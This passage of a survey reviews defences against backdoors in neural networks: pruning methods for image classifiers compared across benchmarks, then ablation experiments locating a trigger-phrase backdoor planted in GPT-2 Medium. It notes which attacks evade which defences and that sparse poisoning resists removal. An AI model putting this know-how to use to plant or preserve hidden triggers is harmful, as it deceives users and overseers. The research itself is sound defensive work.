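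An ordinary neuron might also output 1 but add only half its output to the score for "plane". The same perturbation then reduces the lead of "cat" only from 3.5 to 3.3, so "cat" stays well ahead. If the two neurons have the same average activation, Fine-Pruning ranks them equally. ANP separates them because it measures how perturbing a neuron affects the network's answer, so it can find an active neuron that adds an unusually large amount to the score for the attacker's label.

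ANP will probably still miss some backdoor neurons. In the Fine-Pruning example, the shared neuron computes ReLU(x + 2t). A perturbation scales both of its weights together, so on clean pictures, where t is 0, it still behaves exactly like a ReLU(x) neuron. ANP could identify it only if clean images contained faint traces of the trigger or if the neuron had an unusually strong effect on the target label. ANP can also miss a fully dormant neuron. If the neuron's weighted input and bias are both negative on clean images, multiplying each by a number between 0.6 and 1.4 keeps both negative, so the ReLU still outputs 0.

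Wu and Wang show experimentally that Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes backdoors, but they do not report how active the pruned neurons had been on clean images, so it is unclear how many of those neurons Fine-Pruning would have missed.

### Results on six backdoors

The main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six backdoors. One used the checkerboard trigger, one blended a faint noise pattern over the whole image ("Blend"), two used the trigger that varies between images, and two were clean-label attacks. Of the two with the varying trigger, one had a single target label and the other mapped each class to the next.

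The table gives the average ASR over the six backdoors, with average clean accuracy in brackets. Before any defence these were 97.6% and 94.0%.

| Clean images available | Fine-Pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.2% (86.7%) | 1.9% (93.5%) |
| 500 | 21.3% (92.0%) | 1.2% (92.5%) |
| 50 | 34.2% (90.4%) | 2.1% (87.5%) |

With 500 images, ANP reduced the ASR to below 1% on five of the six backdoors and to 4.0% on the other, while clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points. ANP improved most on Fine-Pruning against Blend, where it left an ASR of 0.5%, compared with 65.4% for Fine-Pruning. But on the checkerboard backdoor, ANP lost more accuracy, ending at 90.2%, compared with 92.2% for Fine-Pruning.

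With 50 images, the ASR stayed low but accuracy fell by 6.5 points, more than with Fine-Pruning. Wu and Wang write that the ASR was always below 5% in this setting, but their figure for Blend is 5.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points between runs. Their checkerboard result, 0.45% with a standard deviation of 0.17, is identical for 500 and 50 images, so one of the two may be a copying error.

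The comparison at 5,000 images probably overstates ANP's advantage. Fine-Pruning lost about 7 points of accuracy and ordinary fine-tuning lost a similar amount, but both lost less with 500 images. Wu and Wang suggest that a network quickly overfits 500 images and therefore stays closer to its original state. Their fine-tuning settings may also have been too aggressive. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned a similar network backdoored with a BadNets trigger, and it lost about 1 point.

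The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method, because Fine-Pruning pruned only the last convolutional layer and ANP pruned every layer. The choice of layer can greatly affect the result. In a small network for handwritten digits, pruning two neurons in the second convolutional layer cut the ASR from 99.99% to 0.43% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Pruning 150 neurons in the later, fully connected layer left an ASR of 4.4% and lowered accuracy by almost 7 points.

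Better evidence that the perturbation helps comes from a control in which Wu and Wang trained the mask on clean loss alone (α = 1). No mask value came near 0. When they still pruned neurons in order of mask value, the ASR fell after about 5% were removed, but clean accuracy also started to fall steeply. Clean accuracy remained high when they trained the mask with the perturbation.

ANP also worked on a fully connected digit classifier, the kind of network in which Bachl and colleagues found that pruning by inactivity failed. Pruning 560 of the 2,000 neurons cut the ASR from 100% to 1.9% and lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The trigger was a plain square in the corner of the image, so the result is little evidence of how well ANP would work against triggers in network traffic.

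### Choosing the budget and the threshold

Wu and Wang call the method insensitive to its settings. On the checkerboard backdoor, values of α from 0.1 to 0.6 and perturbation budgets ε from 0.2 to 0.7 gave acceptable results, though the ASR was still 7.5% at ε = 0.2. Larger budgets reduced clean accuracy.

Their results on Blend are less reassuring. Using 500 clean images, they varied the budget and the number of gradient steps used to find the worst perturbation. Each cell gives the ASR, with the number of pruned neurons in brackets.

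| Steps | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% (159) | 0.5% (233) |
| 2 | 13.4% (188) | 1.3% (239) |
| 5 | 1.1% (235) | 5.3% (281) |
| 10 | 0.9% (259) | 31.3% (296) |

Extra steps help with the small budget, because a single weak step doesn't separate backdoor neurons from the rest, but they do harm with the large one. Wu and Wang explain that too many neurons then look suspicious, so the method can't pick out the right ones. This is awkward for a method defined by its worst perturbation, because at the recommended budget a closer approximation to the worst case leaves more of the backdoor in place.

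The run that left an ASR of 31.3% also had the highest clean accuracy of the eight, 94.3%, so a defender with only clean data would not notice that the backdoor still partly worked.

Wu and Wang prune by threshold rather than by a fixed fraction because the right fraction of neurons differs between architectures. ResNet-18 needed more than 5% pruned before the attack success rate fell, while MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, lost a lot of accuracy beyond 5%. Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked on all four architectures they tried. However, MobileNet-V2 needed a smaller perturbation budget because mask training did not converge at ε = 0.4.

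Wu and Wang propose that a defender who cannot see the ASR choose these numbers by planting a known backdoor in a network of her own, tuning the settings on that network, and reusing them. In support, they show that the ASR varies with α in much the same way for three of their attacks. The procedure is reasonable, but it assumes that the unknown backdoor resembles the one she planted.

Xu and colleagues point out that BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, selects ANP's threshold using the ASR on test images, which a defender would not know. They measured how much ANP lowers the clean accuracy of a network with no working backdoor, trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images. In the BadNets setting, accuracy fell by 2.5 points with the benchmark's threshold and by 6.4 points with a threshold chosen without the ASR. For WaNet, an attack that warps the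 image slightly, the drops were 1.8 and 6.8 points. A customer who runs ANP as a precaution, on a model that may well be clean, should expect a drop closer to the larger figures.

### Adversarial Weight Masking

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, argue that ANP fails when clean data are very scarce or the network is small. ANP relies on perturbed networks tending to predict the attacker's label, but with only ten clean images, the wrong predictions were spread fairly evenly over the classes. In a small VGG network with six convolutional layers, they could find no pruning threshold that gave both a low ASR and high clean accuracy. They attribute this to the size of the unit being pruned, because removing a neuron in a convolutional layer removes a whole channel, including whatever it contributes to the ordinary task.

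Their method, Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM), assigns a mask value to every individual weight and keeps the values between 0 and 1 as they are, so the defender needs no threshold. This is a looser operation than pruning, since it weakens many weights without deleting them. AWM also perturbs the images and leaves the neurons alone:

min over m of [ α · L(x; m⊙θ) + β · max over Δ of L(x + Δ; m⊙θ) + γ · ‖m‖₁ ]

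Here x stands for the clean images and θ for all the network's weights, and the mask m now has one value per weight. Δ is a single pattern added to every image, and the absolute values of its entries may sum to at most τ. The inner step searches for the pattern that causes the most mistakes, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. The outer step lowers the weights that respond to this pattern while preserving accuracy on clean images. The final term, the sum of the mask values times a small number γ, pushes the mask towards 0, and α and β weight the two losses.

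The default τ of 1,000 is generous. It lets the pattern substantially change about a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, whereas one of the real triggers in the experiments had a size of about 115.

When calculating the ASR, Chai and Chen include images that already belong to the target class, while Wu and Wang leave them out. By Chai and Chen's measure, even a perfectly repaired ten-class network has an ASR of about 10%, and they treat anything below 15% as a success. The table gives averages over five backdoors on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets. The original networks had an ASR above 99% and a clean accuracy of 88.2% (ResNet-18) or 86.1% (VGG).

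| Network and clean images | ANP | AWM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 5,000 | 17.3% (85.9%) | 11.4% (86.9%) |
| ResNet-18, 500 | 20.3% (83.5%) | 10.6% (85.2%) |
| ResNet-18, 50 | 12.8% (72.6%) | 12.0% (78.9%) |
| ResNet-18, 10 | 36.2% (61.9%) | 9.8% (75.1%) |
| Small VGG, 500 | 18.0% (66.9%) | 11.8% (79.3%) |

The figures support the criticism most clearly at ten images, one per class, where ANP did badly on both clean accuracy and ASR. Reducing the data from 5,000 images to 50 mainly lowered clean accuracy, and ASR was actually lower with 50. On one backdoor, ANP left an ASR of 38% with 5,000 images and 9% with 50, so a shortage of data can't explain the 38%.

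AWM removed all five backdoors with ten images but lowered accuracy by 13 points, a drop Chai and Chen describe as minimal. On the small VGG network, it failed to fully remove one backdoor with a nearly invisible trigger, which kept an ASR of between 21% and 45% when AWM had 500 images or fewer. With one image for each of 43 classes, AWM left ResNet-18 networks trained to recognise traffic signs with a lower average ASR than ANP did (3.8% against 14.8%), but also with lower accuracy (94.5% against 97.4%).

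Chai and Chen added their changes to ANP one at a time. For the BadNets backdoor with ten images, ANP alone had an accuracy of 53.3% and an ASR of 34.4% in this experiment. Most of the gain came from masking single weights instead of whole neurons, which raised accuracy to 73.3% and lowered the ASR to 10.2%, the level of guessing. Searching for a trigger pattern then raised accuracy to 80.4%. Adding the penalty on the mask lowered accuracy to 76.5%, with an ASR of 9.0%, so the penalty was not worthwhile in this case.

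They also tried an attacker who plants three triggers, hoping the search will find only one. With 500 clean images, AWM reduced each trigger's success rate to between 8% and 13%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 77.0%. They suggest that once AWM has suppressed the most prominent pattern, the next search finds another.

AWM's advantage may not carry over to other settings. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on a wider range of attacks and networks. With two clean images per class, the median attack success rate was 51% after ANP and 79% after AWM.

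Neither Wu and Wang nor Chai and Chen trained the repaired network further, on clean or triggered images, so their results, unlike those of Fine-Pruning, do not show whether the repair survives ordinary training on clean data. Wu and Wang present the absence of fine-tuning as a strength, since ANP achieved the low ASRs without it. Checking is especially important for AWM, because a weight that the mask has reduced to a tenth of its size keeps its sign and its place in the network, and further training might restore it more easily than it could rebuild a deleted neuron.

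## Other ways to score neurons, compared on shared benchmarks

Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, and Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes those whose weights do the most harm when slightly changed. The table lists the main defences that score neurons in other ways and delete the most suspicious ones. All of them need the network's weights but not the real trigger.

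| Method | A neuron is suspicious if | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | a reconstructed trigger changes its activation a lot | clean images |
| Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP) | its weights can strongly amplify a small change in the input | none |
| Entropy-based pruning (EP) | its inputs fall into two separate groups | the poisoned training set |
| Batch-normalisation pruning (BNP) | its inputs on clean images differ from those it had in training | clean images |
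| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) | turning it down helps a damaged network to recover | about 500 labelled clean images |
| Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning (MNP) | its weights are larger than its usefulness on clean images explains | about 500 labelled clean images |

### Activation change under a reconstructed trigger

Measuring a neuron's trigger-activated change requires the real trigger. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define this change for channel k as

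TAC(k) = average over clean images x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(δ(x))‖₂

where F_k(x) is the channel's output and δ(x) is the same image with the trigger added.

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, scores neurons using a reconstructed trigger instead of the real one. For each label, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that, when added to clean images, makes the network give them that label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. The defender then adds that label's pattern to clean images and prunes the neurons whose activations change most.

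Searching for the smallest pattern makes sense if the trigger is a patch, but makes less sense if the trigger covers the whole image. A defender can use the pattern to retrain the network instead of pruning it. The comparisons below treat Neural Cleanse as a retraining method, so they test the reconstructed pattern and not the neuron score.

### Channel Lipschitz constants

A trigger is a small change to an image that has a large effect on the answer, so some channels must amplify it. The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in the image that caused it. Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound that depends only on the weights:

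Lipschitz constant of channel k in layer l ≤ σ(W_k) × σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) × … × σ(W⁽¹⁾)

Here W_k holds the channel's own weights, the other matrices hold the weights of the earlier layers, and σ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch its input. Channels in the same layer share every factor except σ(W_k), so the defender only has to compare that one. She prunes a channel if

σ(W_k) > μ + u·s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of σ(W_k) within the layer. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and to 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. Pruning a ResNet-18 took them 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor.

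This score can find the shared neuron from the Fine-Pruning example, ReLU(x + 2t). Its weights are 1 and 2, so σ = √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, compared with 1 for a neuron that computes ReLU(x). But pruning the shared neuron would still harm clean accuracy.

The threshold also limits how many channels CLP can remove from a layer. At most 1/(1 + u²) of any set of values can lie u or more standard deviations above their mean, so CLP can prune at most 10% of a layer's channels at u = 3 and under 4% at u = 5. If a backdoor occupied a fifth of a layer's channels, at least half of those would survive at u = 3 or higher.

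### Pre-activation distributions

A neuron's pre-activation is its weighted input before the ReLU. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean images, and the trigger raises the mean to 10. If 10% of the training images contain the trigger, the mean over the whole training set is 1 and the variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 10.

The team that developed CLP also proposed two ways to exploit this. EP is for a defender who still has the poisoned training set. She looks for neurons whose pre-activations form two clusters, which gives their distribution an unusually low entropy. BNP is for a defender with only clean images. She compares the mean and variance that batch normalisation layers stored during training (1 and 10 in the example) with those on clean images (0 and 1), and prunes the neurons with the largest mismatch.

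The signal is weaker if the attacker poisons fewer images. With 0.1% of images poisoned, the stored mean and variance would be 0.01 and 1.1, almost the same as on clean images. An attacker who delivers a finished network could presumably also recompute the stored values on clean data first.

### Unlearning and recovering

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, damage the network deliberately and study how it recovers:

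1. The defender trains the network in reverse, raising its loss on clean images until its accuracy is no better than chance.
2. She freezes the damaged weights, gives each channel a mask value between 0 and 1, and adjusts these values to lower the loss on the same images.
3. She returns to the original network and prunes the channels whose mask values ended up low.

The reverse training mostly destroys features of clean images and leaves the backdoor's features intact, so the damaged network tends to give every image the attacker's label. Li, Lyu and colleagues argue that the network then reuses backdoor neurons to make up for the lost features. A simpler explanation may be that turning down the channels that favour the attacker's label is the quickest way to lower the loss.

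Their controls show that both steps matter. On a BadNets backdoor, the full method reduced the ASR to 0.2%, with a clean accuracy of 92.2%. Pruning right after the reverse training also removed the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy to 40.5%. Training the mask without the reverse training preserved clean accuracy but left the ASR at 100%.

More clean data can make the result worse. On two of the five attacks examined, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% as the clean set grew to 10% of the training data.

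### Weight magnitude

Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that do not help to reduce the loss. A neuron with large weights is therefore probably useful for something. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, look for neurons with large weights that contribute little on clean images. The central step of MNP trains a mask to minimise

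L(m⊙θ) + λ · Σ m_k · ‖θ_k‖₂

where L is the loss on clean images, m_k is the mask value of neuron k, and ‖θ_k‖₂ is the size of its weights. Removing a neuron saves λ‖θ_k‖₂, so the mask keeps it only if it lowers the clean loss by more than that.

Removing some individual channels raised both the clean loss and the backdoor's loss, which supports the view that backdoors share channels with ordinary behaviour.

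Penalizing large weights was enough to remove BadNets and WaNet backdoors, but some advanced attacks produce backdoor channels with smaller weights. MNP therefore adds a reverse-training step much like RNP's and one that protects channels important for clean accuracy. Its results do not isolate the effect of weight magnitude.

### What BackdoorBench found

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 16 defences against 12 attacks in a shared codebase, across four datasets and four architectures, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Their comparison is more independent than one by the inventors of a single method, although they also developed some of the defences they tested.

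Most defences did well against BadNets and poorly against Blend, even though Blend is an old attack. They also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes.

The effect of the poisoning rate depended on the score:

- After Fine-Pruning, the ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply.
- After CLP, the ASR rose with the poisoning rate for most attacks. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning involves more neurons in the backdoor, which fits the limit on how many channels CLP can prune.
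- ANP did fairly well at all five rates, apart from a few attacks.
- EP and BNP varied a lot from one attack to another.

BackdoorBench combines the two main measures into a defence effectiveness rating:

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. In the hypothetical traffic-sign example, the careful removal would score 0.95, and the network that answered "warning sign" to every picture would score 0.69. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee that the network works.

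Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench trains the networks for three attacks, including WaNet, without ever lowering the learning rate. These networks start with unusually low accuracy, so any defence that includes fine-tuning can seem to improve them. The rating also hides this problem, because it counts the gain in accuracy as a loss of zero.

To confirm the cause, they swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets and applied fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and a distillation method to networks with at most ten poisoned images. After the swap, the average change in accuracy went from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 0.8 for WaNet, and from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.1 for BadNets. Rankings within one attack are unaffected, because every defence starts from the same network, but it would be wrong to claim that Fine-Pruning does not reduce accuracy on WaNet.

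### Six methods on ten attacks

Li, Jiang and Yi tested most of these methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10%. Each method used 1% of the clean training data, except CLP, which used none. Each cell of the table gives the ASR in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. Before any defence, ASR averaged 99% and clean accuracy averaged 93%. The averages in the last row were recalculated from the ten rows above it because some of the published averages do not match their columns.

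| Attack | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP | MNP | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 25.3 (81) | 1.1 (90) | 1.3 (92) | 0.5 (91) | 0.5 (92) | 5.5 (89) |
| Trojan (pattern built to excite chosen neurons) | 62.6 (83) | 1.3 (91) | 2.9 (91) | 2.0 (92) | 0.9 (92) | 52.7 (91) |
| Blend (faint overlay) | 76.4 (83) | 0.9 (91) | 1.7 (91) | 1.3 (92) | 0.9 (92) | 84.3 (92) |
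| CL (clean-label, with a patch) | 36.4 (81) | 5.5 (90) | 1.5 (90) | 0.8 (90) | 0.6 (91) | 5.7 (90) |
| SIG (clean-label, with faint waves) | 23.6 (88) | 5.4 (92) | 10.4 (90) | 0.9 (91) | 1.3 (94) | 90.2 (91) |
| Input-aware (trigger varies by image) | 39.0 (85) | 1.5 (94) | 4.7 (93) | 2.3 (93) | 0.5 (94) | 98.0 (94) |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 69.7 (81) | 8.9 (91) | 6.4 (91) | 4.0 (92) | 3.6 (92) | 96.5 (91) |
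| FC (imitates clean features) | 98.0 (89) | 77.4 (86) | 65.9 (80) | 1.6 (89) | 1.9 (91) | 99.8 (92) |
| DFST (image style) | 80.8 (86) | 19.8 (91) | 58.8 (87) | 25.7 (92) | 20.4 (95) | 99.0 (94) |
| LIRA (learned, nearly invisible) | 90.5 (87) | 21.3 (84) | 60.6 (80) | 18.6 (90) | 9.7 (89) | 97.3 (90) |
| Average | 60.2 (84) | 14.3 (90) | 21.4 (88) | 5.8 (91) | 4.0 (92) | 72.9 (91) |

ANP, CLP, RNP and MNP each left a lower ASR than Fine-Pruning on every attack. Neural Cleanse worked well only on the two backdoors with a small patch, which is expected because it searches for small patterns.

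The MNP column deserves the least trust because MNP's inventors ran the experiment. The RNP results are more convincing because they come from a rival team. They are also close to what RNP's inventors, Li, Lyu and colleagues, had reported for most attacks. Both teams found an ASR below 2% on FC, for example, but their results differ on DFST, where Li, Lyu and colleagues had reported 4.6%.

### How badly dormancy loses

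Fine-Pruning's results depend heavily on who runs it. Three teams tested it on six of the same attacks, all with ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and about 500 clean images, and found these ASRs:

| Attack | Zheng and colleagues | Li, Lyu and colleagues | Li, Jiang and Yi |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0% | 15.1% | 25.3% |
| Trojan | 86.4% | 56.5% | 62.6% |
| Blend | 3.2% | 68.2% | 76.4% |
| CL | 93.2% | 24.4% | 36.4% |
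| Input-aware | 21.3% | 41.7% | 39.0% |
| WaNet | 1.0% | 68.9% | 69.7% |

By contrast, two teams tested CLP on these attacks, and their results never differed by more than 6 points.

Differences in implementation probably explain much of the variation. Li, Lyu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer until clean accuracy fell below 80%, while Zheng and colleagues tuned the pruning ratio. With tuning, Fine-Pruning did about as well as ANP on Blend and WaNet. It sometimes did better on Tiny ImageNet, where it reduced the input-aware attack's success rate to 0.2%, compared with 4.7% for ANP and 8.7% for CLP. However, its average across all seven attacks was still 47%. The newer scores are better overall, but a single comparison can greatly exaggerate the difference.

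Fine-Pruning also reduces accuracy more when the clean set is small. When Xu and colleagues applied it to nearly clean networks, accuracy fell by 3.8 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points with all of it.

### Good averages with one bad failure

The three teams' main experiments on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and a 12-class subset of ImageNet add up to 47 attack-dataset pairs. Many attacks appear more than once, so the counts below are only a rough guide.

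| Method | Tests | Tests that left an ASR above 50% | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 47 | 31 | 99.6% |
| ANP | 47 | 5 | 87.0% |
| CLP | 30 | 4 | 77.9% |
| RNP | 33 | 0 | 25.7% |
| MNP | 16 | 0 | 20.4% |

ANP's average ASR was between 14% and 18% in all six experiments behind these counts, but its ASR against the most successful attack in each was between 43% and 87%. A defender who chose ANP for its low average would have little protection against those attacks.

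FC caused ANP's worst result in four of the six experiments. This attack makes the backdoor's features resemble those of clean images, and Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that perturbing the weights then no longer separates backdoor neurons from ordinary ones. RNP and MNP did much better against FC, possibly because both include reverse training.

Another of ANP's failures may have more to do with its settings. On a BadNets backdoor that changes each label to the next, Zheng and colleagues found an ASR of 86.2% after ANP, while Li, Lyu and colleagues, who reported ANP's best result, found 6.2%. Zheng and colleagues' results may also contain errors, since their figures for ANP on three other attacks match those for another method to two decimal places.

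Pruning can also lower the ASR but badly damage accuracy. In experiments by Li, Lyu and colleagues on traffic signs with the SIG trigger, ANP reduced the ASR to 0%, but accuracy fell from 96.3% to 22.9%.

### Poisoning rates and architectures

The next table combines results for BadNets on CIFAR-10 from the same three teams, again with the ASR in per cent and clean accuracy in brackets. Two teams label 250 poisoned images as 0.05% of the training set, but 250 out of 50,000 is 0.5%. Zheng and colleagues seem to have swapped their labels for 1% and 10%, so the table swaps them back.

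| Network and poisoning rate | ANP | CLP | RNP | MNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10% | 0.5 (92) | 1.4 (93) | 0.2 (92) | 0.5 (92) |
| ResNet-18, 5% | 1.6 (79) | 6.4 (92) | 0.3 (90) | 0.4 (92) |
| ResNet-18, 1% | 75.8 (59) | 2.8 (94) | 5.3 (85) | 3.3 (88) |
| ResNet-18, 0.5% | 0 (14) | – | 0 (56) | 10.4 (86) |
| VGG-19, 10% | 3.3 (92) | – | 0.4 (93) | – |
| MobileNet-V2, 10% | 5.9 (90) | – | 3.2 (92) | – |
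| EfficientNet-B0, 10% | 3.1 (34) | – | 2.8 (66) | – |

Networks trained on fewer poisoned images are harder to repair with every method except perhaps CLP. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, ANP and RNP removed the backdoor only by ruining the network. Li, Lyu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor learned from few examples is harder to find among ordinary neurons. This is worrying because attackers have good reason to poison as few images as possible.

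EfficientNet-B0, designed to be small, was also difficult to defend. Both methods substantially lowered its accuracy from the original 77%, perhaps because a small network has fewer neurons to spare.

The result for ANP at 1% is hard to reconcile with BackdoorBench, where ANP did fairly well at all poisoning rates. BackdoorBench gives the defender 5% of the clean data instead of 1%. It also uses the ASR on test images to choose ANP's threshold, as Xu and colleagues pointed out.

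### Thresholds chosen by looking at the ASR

A score only puts neurons in order, and the defender still has to decide where to stop. Li, Lyu and colleagues published how RNP's results on a BadNets backdoor change with the threshold:

| Threshold | Neurons pruned | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.4% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.8% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.2% |
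| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.2% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.9% |

A defender who can see the ASR will choose 0.7, the threshold behind the result in the paper's main comparison. A defender who has only clean data and accepts a 1-point loss in accuracy will stop at 0.65, leaving a backdoor that works 81% of the time. If she accepts a 2-point loss, she will reach 0.7 and remove the backdoor. Accuracy differs by only 0.6 points between the two thresholds, or about three images out of 500, so she could easily choose the wrong one.

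When the best threshold is chosen for each attack, the results therefore show what a score could achieve with information the defender lacks. This also makes methods look more reliable than they are, because the results leave out thresholds that suit an attack badly. Li, Lyu and colleagues say that they pruned until accuracy had dropped by about 2%. But in their main experiments on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, the change in test accuracy ranged from a tiny gain to a loss of 5.6 points, so the limit probably varied between attacks. They also tuned the competing methods for each attack, as did Zheng and colleagues, which is fairer to those methods but equally unrealistic.

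Some rules avoid this problem. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* tries pruning ratios from 10% to 95% for Fine-Pruning and uses the largest one that keeps performance on clean inputs within its limit. Li, Jiang and Yi always prune 30 neurons with MNP. The right number presumably depends on the network, and this rule would also remove 30 neurons from a network with no backdoor.

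CLP also has a fixed rule, but a defender without data cannot check whether the setting u suits her network. Zheng and colleagues describe CLP as robust to the choice of u and recommend values of 3 to 4. However, the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work on the other architectures, and Wu and colleagues found that u strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy.

If a score ranks the neurons wrongly, even a defender who knows the ASR may find no usable threshold. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied Fine-Pruning to networks that locate objects in pictures and varied the pruning threshold from 10% to 90%. On three of the networks, the ASR fell below 50% only at thresholds above 50% to 70%, where the networks could no longer detect objects properly. For backdoors that make objects disappear, the ASR rose with more pruning, presumably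 because a network that detects nothing produces the result the attacker wants.

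## Ablating layers and attention heads in language models

Defences for image models usually prune single channels. Researchers studying language models began with larger parts, removing a whole MLP layer or attention head and checking whether the trigger still worked. Some mainly wanted to locate the backdoor, so they used triggered inputs freely and paid less attention to how much the removal harmed the model's other abilities.

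### Early MLP layers in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, started with toy transformers that had three layers and 338,000 parameters. They trained the models on lists of words in which positive words followed positive words and negative words followed negative ones. In 3% of the lists, a positive trigger word switched the list from positive to negative words. To measure the backdoor, they counted how many of the model's ten most likely next words were negative.

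After a positive word and the trigger, the share of negative outputs was 35% in a model that learned positive and negative words, and 23% in a model that also learned neutral words. Mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average, reduced this share to zero when applied to any single MLP layer. Ablating the second attention layer raised the share to 44% and 63%, respectively, while ablating the first reduced it to zero but made the output incoherent. Lamparth and Reuel computed the averages from inputs without the trigger so that ablation would not reintroduce part of the backdoor's signal.

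When Lamparth and Reuel froze the MLP layers during the poisoned training, the model still learned a backdoor, although learning took 50% longer and the backdoor produced a 60% lower negative share. Ablation therefore shows which parts one trained model relies on, but the backdoor might form elsewhere in another training run.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, they inserted a three-word trigger phrase and replaced a later sentence with a toxic one. Their ASR is the average toxicity probability that a classifier assigns to the model's responses to triggered prompts, so an ASR of 0.29 does not mean that 29% of the responses were toxic. The table shows the ASR after mean-ablating one part at a time.

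| Layer | MLP ablated | Attention ablated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The zero in the first row of ablations again reflects a broken model, because GPT-2 stopped writing coherent text without its first layer. Elsewhere, the early MLP layers mattered most, and layers 9 to 24 made no significant difference.

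Ablating the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together lowered the ASR to 0.12, barely below the 0.13 from ablating layer 3 alone. The two layers may overlap in function, and the rest of the backdoor may depend on other parts of the model. Validation loss rose from 3.25 to 3.34, a roughly 9% increase in perplexity. The same ablation in a GPT-2 Medium without the backdoor raised the loss by 0.08, so the increase seems to come from losing two useful layers and to have little to do with the backdoor.

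### Putting the backdoor back

If ablating a layer lowers the ASR, the layer may have carried the backdoor's signal, or removing it may have disturbed the later layers so much that they could no longer produce the attacker's output. To tell these explanations apart, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the two MLP layers with something much simpler that should carry little besides the backdoor.

They recorded each layer's outputs and found the directions along which these varied most, known as principal components. For a hidden state h, the replacement layer outputs

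σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂·h)a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are two of these directions and σ₁ and σ₂ are adjustable numbers. The replacement measures how far h points along each direction, scales the result and passes it on. It has none of the original layer's other functions.

With this replacement in both layers, the ASR rose from 0.12 to 0.19, but with different values of σ it fell to 0.07. The validation loss stayed between 3.34 and 3.35 throughout, so general damage to the model cannot explain the changes in ASR. The toxicity on prompts without the trigger stayed at 0.01. This is fairly good evidence that the two layers carried part of the backdoor's signal.

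The reinsertion restored only 0.07 of the 0.17 that the ablation had removed. Lamparth and Reuel also adjusted σ to restore the backdoor, so the result shows that two directions can produce part of the effect, but the original layers may have produced it in a more complicated way. In the toy models, they checked that such replacements do not create a backdoor wherever they are inserted, and found that changing the scaling in a replaced attention layer had little effect on the triggered outputs.

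The two MLP layers also cannot produce the backdoor on their own. When Lamparth and Reuel put the same kind of replacement into an ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the ASR was only 0.03. It rose to 0.06 when they also edited the trigger words' embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent the words in the model) by copying in some numbers from a swear word's embedding. The backdoor evidently depends on how the model represents the trigger before the MLP layers process it.

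A defender who controls the fine-tuning may not need to locate the backdoor. When Lamparth and Reuel froze one MLP layer while training on the poisoned data, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.12 to 0.14 instead of 0.29, with no increase in loss. This worked even for layers 13, 16 and 22, which are in the part of the network where ablation had hardly any effect. The resulting ASR was about the same as after ablating two carefully chosen layers, but freezing has to be done during training, so it cannot remove a backdoor from a finished model.

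### How to score an attention head

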